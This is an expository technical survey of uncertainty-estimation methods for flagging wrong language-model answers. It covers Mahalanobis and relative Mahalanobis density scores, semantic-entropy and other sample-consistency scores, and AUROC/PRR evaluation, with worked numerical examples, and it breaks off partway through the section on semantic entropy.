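# Density-based and sample-consistency uncertainty estimation for detecting wrong language-model outputs

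## The task, the two kinds of score, and how they are judged

Uncertainty estimation techniques for language models assign a number to a model's answer, or to the question behind it, in the hope that wrong answers will score higher than right ones. A system can use this uncertainty score to withhold its most doubtful answers, pass them to a person, or check them further. Unlike a fact-checker, who looks a claim up, these techniques use only the model's probabilities, its internal vectors, or further answers from it. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, state the aim as one of ranking, in which a right answer from the test data should have a lower score than a wrong one. The score therefore doesn't have to be a probability and can run from zero to several thousand, provided it puts answers in a useful order.

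Density-based scores measure how unusual the model's internal representation of an answer is compared with representations from a reference set of examples. Sample-consistency scores measure how much the model's answers disagree when it is asked the same question several times.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token in the text so far, each layer of the network computes a vector, the token's hidden state at that layer (also called its representation or embedding). From the last layer's hidden state at the latest position the model computes one raw number, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_v$ into probabilities:

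$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{w}\exp(z_w/T)}$$

The system picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation until the model produces a stop token or the text reaches a length limit. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

The $T$ in the formula is the temperature. Setting $T=1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while lower values concentrate them on the most likely tokens and higher values make them more even. Suppose that, after the question "What is the capital of Australia?", a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.7 and "Canberra" 0.3 at $T=1$. The same logits yield about 0.84 and 0.16 at a temperature of 0.5, and about 0.60 and 0.40 at 2. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) describes how a lower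 temperature improves the quality of the text but reduces its diversity. The choice of temperature therefore matters for a score based on disagreement among samples, because it affects how much the samples disagree.

### One question, two scores

Stay with the Australian question, and suppose the model's answer is "Sydney", which is wrong.

Before a density-based score can be used on a user's question, the developer collects a reference set, runs the model over it and stores the hidden states. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, set aside 1,000 training examples per dataset for this step. They suggest averaging the decoder's last-layer hidden states over the generated tokens, which gives one vector per answer. The developer then fits a probability distribution to these vectors, usually a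 Gaussian with a mean and a covariance. Scoring a new question requires only one answer from the model. If that answer is "Sydney", the same averaging gives a new vector, and the score is its distance from the centre of the reference set, scaled by how much the reference vectors spread in each direction.

Density-based methods assume that wrong answers lie farther from the data used for fitting. Vashurin and colleagues describe these methods as good at spotting inputs unlike that data, and a question in an unfamiliar language or format could well be far from it. The wrong answer "Sydney" may not be, because it replies to an ordinary geography question and may produce a vector much like that of any other city name.

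A sample-consistency score requires additional sampled answers but no reference set. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) draw ten answers per question at temperature 1. With the probabilities above, about seven would be "Sydney" and three "Canberra", in various wordings. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral to another, can identify "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as having the same meaning. A seven-to-three split gives a middling uncertainty score, while ten different cities would give a very high one.

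Sample-consistency scoring relies on the assumption that a model without the relevant knowledge will give varying answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For example, when asked about the target of the drug Sotorasib under identical instructions, a model sometimes gives the correct answer, KRASG12 C, and sometimes the incorrect KRASG12 D. They distinguish confabulation from a common misconception that a model has learned and repeats consistently. If all ten samples were "Sydney", the answer would get the lowest possible uncertainty score because the samples would not disagree.

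A density-based score computed from an answer's hidden states applies to that answer, while many sample-consistency scores apply to the question. The seven-to-three split, for example, gives the same score whether the user sees "Sydney" or "Canberra". Agnimo and colleagues treat uncertainty as a property of the question by default and regard scores for a single response as stand-ins for it. But tests compare both kinds of score with the correctness of one particular answer, so a question-level score can mark a right answer as doubtful merely because the model might easily have given another.

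A model's sampled answers can disagree for more than one reason. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and better training could in principle reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the task itself, where several answers are acceptable, and more training data would not remove it. For example, a model that knows Australia's geography well will still give varied answers to "Name a city in Australia". *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) adds that a model can have the answer and still word it in several equally correct ways, which is why methods that compare samples compare their meanings. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way division too crude for language models, where randomness that arises from the prompt mixes with gaps in the model's knowledge. The division is still useful for error detection because, as Kang and colleagues point out, any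 test against correctness labels in effect rewards a score for tracking epistemic uncertainty.

### The cheap baselines

Both families have to compete with something much simpler. A model already assigns a probability to every token it writes, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer $y$ to the question $x$:

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Maximum sequence probability (MSP) is the baseline that uses this number alone:

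$$U_{\mathrm{MSP}} = 1-P(y\mid x)$$

Agnimo and colleagues checked the code of LM-Polygraph, the open-source library behind both their benchmark and that of Vashurin and colleagues, and found that it returns $-\log P(y\mid x)$ under the same name. The ranking of answers is identical either way. Perplexity averages over the length of the answer before it exponentiates:

$$U_{\mathrm{PPL}}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\Big)$$

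Because perplexity averages over tokens and MSP does not, the two baselines can rank two phrasings of the same wrong answer in opposite orders. If a model names Australia's capital as "Sydney" in one token with probability 0.7, the MSP score is 0.30 and the perplexity is 1.43. If it instead writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney." in seven tokens, with a probability of 0.95 for each of the other six, the MSP score rises to 0.49 because every extra token lowers the product of the probabilities. Perplexity falls to 1.10 because the six easy tokens dilute the doubtful one.

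MSP is simple but hard to beat on short answers. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Vashurin and colleagues found it the best of all the methods they tried for one of their two models and second best for the other. It did much worse than the leading methods on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The researchers complain that many papers leave MSP out and compare their new method with entropy-based scores that often do worse. MSP requires token probabilities, which a company selling access to its model may not provide.

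### What counts as wrong

To test a score, researchers need a label for every answer in the test set. The score never uses the label, but the label determines what the score is supposed to detect, and papers define errors rather differently.

In the plainest sense, an answer is wrong if it is false about the world. It can also be wrong because the text supplied with the question does not support it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows that an answer can be wrong in one sense and right in the other. In one example, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and a user asks where the Games took place according to the document. A model that answers "Paris" is right about the world but unfaithful to its source. In another, a model with training data up to September 2023 gives Tokyo as the latest Summer Games. That was false when the paper was written, but it agreed with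 everything in the model's training data, so the paper does not call it a hallucination. It keeps that word for text that conflicts with the supplied context ("intrinsic") or with the training data ("extrinsic"). A description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, is an extrinsic case.

The model would probably answer Tokyo on every run, so its sample-consistency uncertainty score would be low. That low score is a missed error if the label records whether the answer is factually true, but a success if the label records hallucination in Bang and colleagues' sense, because the answer is not a hallucination under that definition.

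In practice, the labels are even narrower. Agnimo and colleagues test on RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators marked passages that conflict with the supplied context or lack support in it. A response counts as an error if it contains even one such passage, whether or not the passage is true. Responses average 194 tokens. In their short-answer task, a second language model compares the response with a reference answer. A third task concerns things that do not exist, and a response counts as an error if it accepts the false premise.

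Other studies score quality on a continuous scale and test whether a detector can find low-quality outputs. This suits translation and summarisation, where few outputs are simply true or false. Vashurin and colleagues use COMET for translations, ROUGE-L (which measures word overlap with a reference text) for summaries, and AlignScore, a model that estimates whether one text supports another, for several tasks. They warn particularly about overlap measures. An output that differs from the reference only by a "not" has the opposite meaning but still gets a high overlap score, so a detector that flagged it would be penalised.

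### AUROC and PRR

Once each answer has a score and a label, papers in this literature mainly use two summary statistics. For example, a set of six answers might have two wrong ones, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and four right ones, with scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. For example, if two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and one right answer scores 0.7 while the other three score below 0.6, there are eight pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all four right ones, and the wrong answer at 0.6 scores higher than three, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

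AUROC needs a yes-or-no label, so a researcher with a continuous quality measure must choose a cut-off. Vashurin and colleagues object that these choices have been so arbitrary that results from different papers cannot be compared. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) avoids the cut-off. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), a study of software that turns sentences into graphs of their meaning, describes the procedure: sort the outputs by uncertainty, remove the most uncertain, average the quality of the rest, and repeat at higher rejection rates. For the six answers, quality is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. An oracle that knew the labels would reject both wrong answers first, while random rejection would on average leave accuracy unchanged.

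| Answers rejected | Accuracy of the rest, example score | Accuracy of the rest, oracle | Expected accuracy, random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Mean | 0.869 | 0.911 | 0.667 |

The PRR is the share of the oracle's gain over random rejection that the score achieves:

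$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{0.869-0.667}{0.911-0.667}\approx 0.83$$

Zero means no better than random. A negative value means that rejecting the "uncertain" answers makes the remainder worse.

Two rankings can have the same AUROC but different PRRs. Suppose one method ranks six answers, from most to least uncertain, as right, wrong, wrong, right, right, right, and another ranks them as wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right. The AUROC is 0.75 for both, but the PRR is 0.69 for the first and 0.60 for the second. The second PRR is lower because a wrong answer with a fairly low uncertainty score remains as the retained set shrinks, which lowers the set's average accuracy. Kang and colleagues report a similar difference for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Weighting token probabilities by importance and simply asking the model to state its confidence have nearly equal AUROCs (0.763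 and 0.759), but their PRRs are 0.635 and 0.547.

A PRR also depends on which rejection rates are averaged and how rejected answers are counted. Agnimo and colleagues average over all rejection rates from 0 to 1. *ReDAct* (2026), a study of when a language-model agent should defer to another model, stops at 50%, on the ground that heavy rejection artificially inflates quality. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) also mentions reports of artefacts beyond that point, and leaves their effect on PRR to future work. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), which later papers cite for the metric, Malinin and Gales replace rejected predictions with an oracle's, so rejected answers stay in the average and count as correct. The six answers above have a PRR of 0.83 over the full range, 0.69 if rejection stops at three of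 the six, and 0.75 under the replacement rule. Under that rule, the PRR for yes-or-no labels always equals twice the AUROC minus one. A difference of that size between two papers may therefore come entirely from how they calculate PRR, rather than from their methods.

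## Fitting a density to a model's internal representations

To set up the density-based procedure for a model that answers trivia questions, a developer chooses a reference set, runs the model on it, averages each answer's hidden states at one layer, and estimates the mean and covariance of the resulting vectors. After this one-time setup, each new answer needs only the same averaging and a distance calculation.

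The method doesn't require labeling the reference answers as right or wrong. But most of the steps involve choices, and some of these change what the score measures.

### The reference set

*LM-Polygraph* (2023), which introduced the library of that name, describes density-based methods as approximating the distribution of the model's training data. If a model has one narrow task, a developer can fit the density to examples from the training data itself. For example, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fine-tuned a summarisation model on BBC news articles and fitted their density to 10,000 examples from the same data.

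That is impractical for a general-purpose language model. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, point out that the pretraining dataset is extremely large and usually not public. They add that the model would probably do badly on some of this data anyway, so resembling it would not make an answer good. Researchers therefore use a sample of the task's own training data instead. Agnimo and colleagues, for example, fit a separate density for each of their four tasks.

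After the substitution, the distance measures how far an answer is from a sample of trivia answers, and gives little information about what the model learned in pretraining. A good answer to a programming question could lie far from that sample.

Developers also have to decide whose answers to use. Ren and colleagues represent their task by reference summaries and translations from the dataset. In that case the distance can also pick up differences between the reference texts and the model's own. Agnimo and colleagues average over generated tokens instead. A reference set of the model's own answers contains mistakes in whatever proportion the model makes them, and if the model often gives a country's largest city as its capital, such answers help to define what counts as normal. (Vazhentsev and colleagues keep only the answers that pass a quality check.)

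### The layer and the averaging

Ren and colleagues worked with encoder-decoder models, in which one network reads the input and another writes the output. They averaged each network's final-layer hidden states to get an input vector and an output vector for every example. Most chat models are decoder-only, meaning a single network handles both the question and the answer. Vazhentsev and colleagues cite evidence that the middle layers of these models may be more suitable than the last.

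Averaging hidden states over tokens gives every answer a vector of the same size, whatever its length, but it reduces the influence of the token that makes the answer right or wrong. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney.", which takes seven tokens, the city's hidden state makes up one seventh of the average. Replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" changes that hidden state and, more weakly, the full stop's, which depends on the preceding text. The other five stay the same. Vazhentsev and colleagues cite research suggesting that averaged vectors may be useless for judging large models' answers and that the first or last generated token is a better choice. They doubt that any fixed position is always the informative one, since the informative position is likely to vary with the task.

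### The Mahalanobis distance

Write $h_1,\dots,h_n$ for the reference vectors and $h$ for the vector of a new answer. The mean and the covariance are

$$\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i,\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i-\mu)(h_i-\mu)^{\top}$$

and the squared Mahalanobis distance (MD) is

$$D^2(h)=(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)$$

The inverse covariance gives less weight to differences in directions where the reference vectors vary a lot. For example, suppose two-dimensional reference vectors have a mean of zero, variances of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and no covariance. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are $9/4=2.25$ and $9/1=9$. If the reference distribution is Gaussian, about a third of its vectors have a larger Mahalanobis distance than the first point, and only about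 one in ninety have a larger distance than the second.

Correlations between dimensions also affect the distance. If both dimensions have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the point (1, 1) has a squared distance of about 1.05, while (1, −1) has a squared distance of 20. The second point is farther away because its coordinates, though ordinary individually, are very unusual in combination.

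Ren and colleagues note that the squared distance is twice the negative log-likelihood under the fitted Gaussian, up to an additive constant. For a new vector drawn from the same Gaussian, the average squared distance equals the number of dimensions, so a score of 4,000 can be normal for a model whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions.

All this assumes that the reference vectors form a single cloud around one centre. *Rainproof* (2022) disputes this assumption for text generation. In classification, developers can fit a separate mean for every class. Generated text has no classes, but a two-dimensional projection of a translation model's encoder states still shows several clusters. Distance from a single mean can then be misleading. If half the reference vectors lie near (−5, 0) and half near (5, 0), the mean is at (0, 0), where there are no data, and a new vector there gets the lowest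 possible uncertainty score.

### Subtracting the distance to a background

A large MD can mean that an answer is unusual for the task or merely that it is unusual text. Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) is an attempt to separate the two. The developer fits a second Gaussian, with its own mean and covariance, to a broad background corpus and subtracts the distance to it:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(h)=\mathrm{MD}(h)-\mathrm{MD}_0(h)$$

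Ren and colleagues used C4, a large collection of English web pages, as the background for summarisation. For translation they used sentence pairs from ParaCrawl, a web-based English-French dataset. Replacing ParaCrawl with C4 sentences made little difference. They fitted the background output Gaussian to the model's own summaries and translations, which avoids the need for human-written references. The model's outputs on unfamiliar text are also more likely to contain its typical faults, which sharpens the contrast with the task data.

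Agnimo and colleagues point out that an answer far from both the task and the background gets a low RMD, because RMD subtracts the background distance from the task distance. An answer with a distance of 100 from the task and 99 from the background scores 1, while one with distances of 70 and 60 scores 10. Text unlike either, such as a garbled string, can therefore get a lower uncertainty score than a fluent answer on an unexpected topic.

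RMD also depends on a detail that is harmless for MD, namely whether one takes the square root. Squaring preserves the order of positive numbers, so $D$ and $D^2$ rank answers identically. Differences between squares don't behave this way. Let one answer have unsquared distances of 3 to the task and 2 to the background, and another answer distances of 2 and 0.5:

| | Task distance | Background distance | RMD, squared distances | RMD, unsquared distances |
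|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 3 | 2 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Second answer | 2 | 0.5 | 4 − 0.25 = 3.75 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |

With squared distances the first answer is the more uncertain one, and without squaring it is the second.

Both conventions are in use. Ren and colleagues, Vashurin and colleagues and Vazhentsev and colleagues all define RMD with squared distances. Agnimo and colleagues took their formulas from an audit of the LM-Polygraph code, and these have the square root. So the formula in the paper on the LM-Polygraph benchmark and the computation in at least one version of the library can order the same answers differently. The squared version has the clearer justification, because it is twice the logarithm of a likelihood ratio plus a constant:

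$$D^2(h)-D_0^2(h)=2\log\frac{p_0(h)}{p(h)}+\text{constant}$$

Here $p$ is the density fitted to the task and $p_0$ the density fitted to the background. The unsquared difference has no such reading.

### Too few vectors for the covariance

The formulas for MD and RMD contain $\Sigma^{-1}$, but the usual reference sets have too few vectors for this inverse to exist. Llama 2 7B, one of the models that Agnimo and colleagues test, has hidden states of 4,096 numbers. After the mean is subtracted, a reference set of 1,000 averaged vectors spans at most 999 directions. The estimated variance is zero in the remaining 3,097 or more, so $\Sigma$ cannot be inverted. Ren and colleagues did not have this problem with their translation model because they fitted 100,000 vectors in 512 dimensions.

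One remedy is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the covariance only in the directions where the reference vectors vary. But when there are fewer vectors than dimensions and none of the vectors is redundant, every reference vector gets exactly the same squared distance from the mean, so the distance cannot be used to tell which reference answers are typical. With 1,000 vectors, that squared distance is $999^2/1000$, or about 998.

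Another remedy is to add a small number $\varepsilon$ to every variance, so that none is zero. Choosing this over the pseudo-inverse can reverse which of two points gets the larger distance. Suppose the reference vectors have a variance of 4 along the first axis and none along the second, and compare the points (4, 0) and (2, 0.1). Under the pseudo-inverse, their squared distances are 4 and 1. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, they are about 4 and 11, because the second point's squared coordinate along the second axis, 0.01, is divided by 0.001. In 4,096 dimensions, thousands of directions can contribute like this. The score then mostly measures how much of the new vector lies outside the space that the reference vectors span, and its size depends on $\varepsilon$.

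Vashurin and colleagues, Agnimo and colleagues, and Vazhentsev and colleagues all write a plain $\Sigma^{-1}$ in their definitions of MD, which does not determine the score when $\Sigma$ is singular. Before comparing MD results from two implementations, one should check in the code how each handles the inversion and what value of $\varepsilon$ it adds, if any.

Robust density estimation (RDE) avoids much of the problem by reducing the number of dimensions first. Agnimo and colleagues trace it to work by Yoo and colleagues from 2022 on detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to fool a text classifier. RDE has two stages. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most and drops the rest. Kernel PCA does the same after an implicit nonlinear transformation: it compares every pair of reference vectors with a similarity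 function and extracts the main components from the resulting table of similarities, which allows it to follow curved or irregular clouds. (Vashurin and colleagues speak only of PCA, but the formula from the code audit has kernel PCA.)

The second stage fits the mean and the covariance in the reduced space with the minimum covariance determinant method. This searches for the subset of a given size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, in other words the most compact group, and estimates both quantities from that group alone. With the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, and a subset size of four, it drops the 100. The mean falls from 22 to 2.5 and the variance from about 1,900 to 1.7. A new value of 30 has a squared distance of 0.03 if the outlier stays in and of about 454 if it does not. If $\tilde h$ is the reduced vector and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are the robust estimates, the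 score is

$$\mathrm{RDE}(h)=\sqrt{(\tilde h-\hat\mu)^{\top}\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,(\tilde h-\hat\mu)}$$

Robust fitting helps if the outliers in the reference set are mostly bad answers. But it doesn't use information about which answers are correct, so it is just as likely to drop rare good answers.

### Earlier uses: spotting unfamiliar inputs

Researchers first developed these scores to recognise inputs unlike those a model had been trained on, rather than to detect wrong outputs. The results that established the method's reputation, roughly from 2018 to 2023, concern that original use, and none of them comes from a large chat model.

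This approach started in image classification. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) fitted one Gaussian per class to the internal features of trained image classifiers, with a separate mean for each class and a shared covariance matrix. An image's score was its distance to the nearest class mean. One test used a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and took its unfamiliar images from LSUN, a set of scenes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-100 images, the method detected 90.9% of the LSUN images, compared with 45.6% for ODIN, the best earlier method.

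This result depended on two additions to the plain distance. One combined the distances from all layers, with weights learned on validation data, and the other altered each image slightly to bring it closer to its nearest class before scoring. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house-number photographs as the unfamiliar images, the last-layer distance alone had an AUROC of 0.939, which was better than the classifier's own confidence (0.899) but worse than ODIN (0.967). With both additions, the AUROC rose to 0.991. The basic MD score for language models uses neither.

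Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, applied the method to text. A dialogue system must identify which of its known intents a user's request expresses, and detect when it expresses none of them. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a text encoder, on the known intents and compared the distance to the nearest intent with a baseline, the classifier's highest probability. On CLINC150, which has 150 intents, 4,500 ordinary test requests and 1,000 out-of-domain ones, the distance raised AUROC from the baseline's 0.971 to 0.984. At a threshold that caught 95% of the out-of-domain requests, it cut the share of ordinary requests wrongly rejected from 11.6% to 6.8%. The distance also had a higher AUROC on the other two datasets, ROSTD (0.998 against 0.993) and SNIPS (0.976 against 0.953).

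Much of this depended on the representations. Fine-tuning had grouped the requests for each intent tightly and well apart from the others. When an older convolutional network replaced RoBERTa, the distance scored 0.871 on SNIPS, below the baseline's 0.937. Even with RoBERTa, the system wrongly accepted some requests it could not handle. For example, it accepted "read my friend's text message", which closely resembles requests for CLINC150's intent for sending text messages.

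Ren and colleagues were among those who extended the method from classification to generated text. Their summarisation model, fine-tuned on BBC articles, had to process news from other publishers as well as forum posts and chat dialogues. The AUROC here is the probability that an example from an unfamiliar dataset scores higher than one from the BBC test set:

| Unfamiliar dataset | Perplexity | Input MD | Input RMD | Output MD | Output RMD |
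|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Newsroom (38 news publishers) | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions (ForumSum) | 0.800 | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Chat dialogues (SAMSum) | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

On CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity did worse than chance, which means that the model tended to be more confident on another publisher's news than on the BBC's. Subtracting the background raised the AUROC on all five datasets, most for the input score on CNN and Daily Mail articles. It also helped on all but one of the translation datasets. For passages from the Koran, the AUROC of the input score rose from 0.737 to 0.957. But a simple logistic regression, trained to tell task vectors from background vectors, beat RMD on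 both news datasets, with an AUROC of 0.997 on CNN and Daily Mail articles when it used the input vectors. RMD's advantage was that its scores placed the other news datasets between the BBC articles and the informal texts, whereas the classifier's scores for other news and informal texts largely overlapped.

Vazhentsev and others also published a 2023 paper on out-of-domain detection for sequence-to-sequence models. Their later paper cites it, along with the paper by Ren and colleagues, as showing that MD works well for this purpose.

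### From unfamiliar inputs to wrong answers

Using such a score to find wrong answers assumes that errors lie where the reference data are sparse. The reasoning for this combines two claims. The first, from Kang and colleagues, is that a model forced to answer without enough knowledge is more likely to fabricate. The second is that when a model lacks knowledge, its hidden-state vector falls in a region with few reference points.

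Sometimes both links hold. Ren and colleagues' BBC-trained model summarised CNN articles, which were unfamiliar to it, with the useless sentence "All images are copyrighted". The second link is the weaker one, as the "Sydney" example suggests, because a model can lack one particular fact about a familiar kind of question. A model can also do well on data labelled out-of-domain. Legal texts had that label in Ren and colleagues' translation tests, but RMD gave them low scores, marking them as familiar. Its input-side AUROC was only 0.389, so it failed to detect them as out-of-domain. But the model translated these texts well, so the low scores were appropriate for detecting bad translations.

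Ren and colleagues tested the assumption by correlating their scores with quality. Crowd workers rated summaries from one to five, and Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well a score's ranking agrees with theirs (0 means no agreement and 1 a perfect match). When BBC articles and unfamiliar texts were mixed, $\tau$ was 0.385 for output RMD and 0.300 for perplexity. On BBC articles alone, it was 0.053 for output RMD and 0.015 for input RMD, while perplexity fell only to 0.256. The workers rated at most 100 summaries per dataset, which is too few to distinguish 0.05 from zero. In translation, where quality was measured automatically, the pattern was similar but weaker. Within the familiar domain, the correlation was 0.147 for input RMD and 0.309 for perplexity.

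A mixed test set can thus make a density-based score look like an error detector when it only separates questions by source. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 familiar questions wrong and 60 of 100 unfamiliar ones. A score that ranks every unfamiliar question above every familiar one, but orders questions randomly within each group, has an AUROC of 0.71 for detecting errors overall and 0.5 within either group. The score is therefore useful to a service that receives both kinds of question, but not to one whose questions all resemble the reference set.

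Ren and colleagues recommend combining perplexity with RMD because perplexity is much less useful on unfamiliar text, while RMD is useful mainly when such text is present. On the chat dialogues, for example, perplexity's correlation with the ratings dropped to 0.068. Adding the percentile ranks of perplexity and output RMD gave a correlation of 0.415 on the mixed set, higher than either score alone. On BBC articles, the sum's correlation was 0.250, about the same as perplexity alone.

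Agnimo and colleagues therefore interpret density-based scores as signals of familiarity rather than of the model's confidence in a response. *LM-Polygraph* describes these scores as capturing only epistemic uncertainty, so they cannot flag an ambiguous question that resembles the reference data. They also miss epistemic uncertainty when the gap in the model's knowledge does not change the averaged vector. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe earlier results on generated text as notably poor.

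## Scoring agreement among sampled answers

Sample-consistency scores rely on the assumption that gaps in a model's knowledge make its answers vary, even when the averaged vector is ordinary. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) illustrate this in *SelfCheckGPT* with two unfinished sentences. A model trained on a lot of text about Lionel Messi is likely to give "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a". The probabilities after "John Smith is a" may be nearly flat, so repeated sampling produces different professions. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* links the model's tendency to answer anyway to training that rewards fluent answers over abstention.

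Vashurin and colleagues describe a procedure that many of these scores share. The system samples several answers to one question, computes the similarity of every pair, and reduces these similarities to a single number. Some scores also use the probabilities the model gave its answers.

Suppose a model answers the Australian question ten times, with "Canberra" six times, "Sydney" three times and "Melbourne" once.

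### Drawing the samples

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, drew ten answers per question, and Manakul and colleagues drew twenty. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, also used twenty by default, but found that three were enough to make rejecting uncertain answers useful on TriviaQA. But small samples are noisy. If the model's true probabilities for the three cities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, three samples all name the same city 24% of the time, which gives the question the lowest possible uncertainty score. With ten samples, this happens 0.6% of the time.

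Sampling temperature can also affect how well these scores detect errors. On TriviaQA, the score that Kuhn and colleagues tested had its best AUROC at an intermediate temperature of 0.5, which balanced the diversity of the samples against their accuracy. The later paper *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* used a temperature of 1 and reports that the method is not particularly sensitive to such details. Temperature does change the size of the score, however. If each city name is one token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 turns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and their entropy falls from 0.898 to 0.594. A threshold chosen at one temperature is therefore wrong at another. At a temperature of zero, all samples are identical, so the scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

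A developer can also search for different answers on purpose. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) takes this approach and reports better results than existing methods on several question-answering tasks. Counting answers then no longer gives a valid estimate of the model's probabilities, because a sampler that avoids repeats would return "Canberra" once and "Melbourne" once, however likely each one is. The score has to weight the answers another way, usually by their token probabilities.

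### Comparing the answers

Exact matching is enough if every sample is a bare city name. Real answers vary in wording, and the way to handle this with the least computation is to measure word overlap. The Jaccard similarity, one of the measures that Lin and colleagues test, divides the number of words that two answers share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. It can rate contradictory answers as more similar than answers that agree. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" share five of seven words, a similarity of 0.71, while the first sentence and the bare answer "Canberra" have a similarity of only 0.17.

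An NLI model compares meanings instead. Kuhn and colleagues put the question in front of each answer, because "Paris." on its own is not a statement and entails nothing. They checked the model's judgements of equivalence against 300 hand-labelled generations, and it was right for 92.7% on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. A general-purpose language model can do the same job, and the later paper used GPT-3.5 because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

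Lin and colleagues measure the similarity between two answers as either the NLI model's probability of entailment or one minus its probability of contradiction. In one example, ten answers to a question about why the plague of Athens was so devastating include "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". Few of the ten contradict each other, so the contradiction-based measure gives a low uncertainty score to a mostly worthless set. The entailment-based measure gives a high score, and it generally did better in their tests.

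A third option is to represent each answer as a vector and compare the vectors.

### Counting pairs and counting meanings

Lexical similarity is the average similarity over all pairs of samples:

$$\mathrm{LexSim}(x)=\frac{2}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sim}(y_i,y_j)$$

Here $S$ is the number of samples and $y_i$ is the $i$-th answer to the question $x$. Kuhn and colleagues use ROUGE-L as the similarity. When each answer is just a city name, both answers are Canberra in 15 pairs and Sydney in 3, so 18 of the 45 pairs match and the lexical similarity is 0.40. Subtracting this from 1 gives an uncertainty score of 0.60.

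The number of meanings (or semantic sets) is the number of groups you get by putting answers with the same meaning together. In the example it is 3. It would also be 3 if the model had said "Canberra" eight times and each of the other cities once, although the model would be much more consistent.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy takes the size of the groups into account. A program goes through the samples one by one and compares each with a member of every existing group. If the two answers entail each other, the new one joins the group, and if it matches no group, it starts its own. The score is the entropy of the distribution over groups:

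$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\,\log p(c\mid x)$$

where $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the model's answer belongs to group $c$. The count-based version, also called discrete semantic entropy, uses each group's share of the samples:

$$-(0.6\log 0.6+0.3\log 0.3+0.1\log 0.1)\approx 0.898\text{ nats}$$

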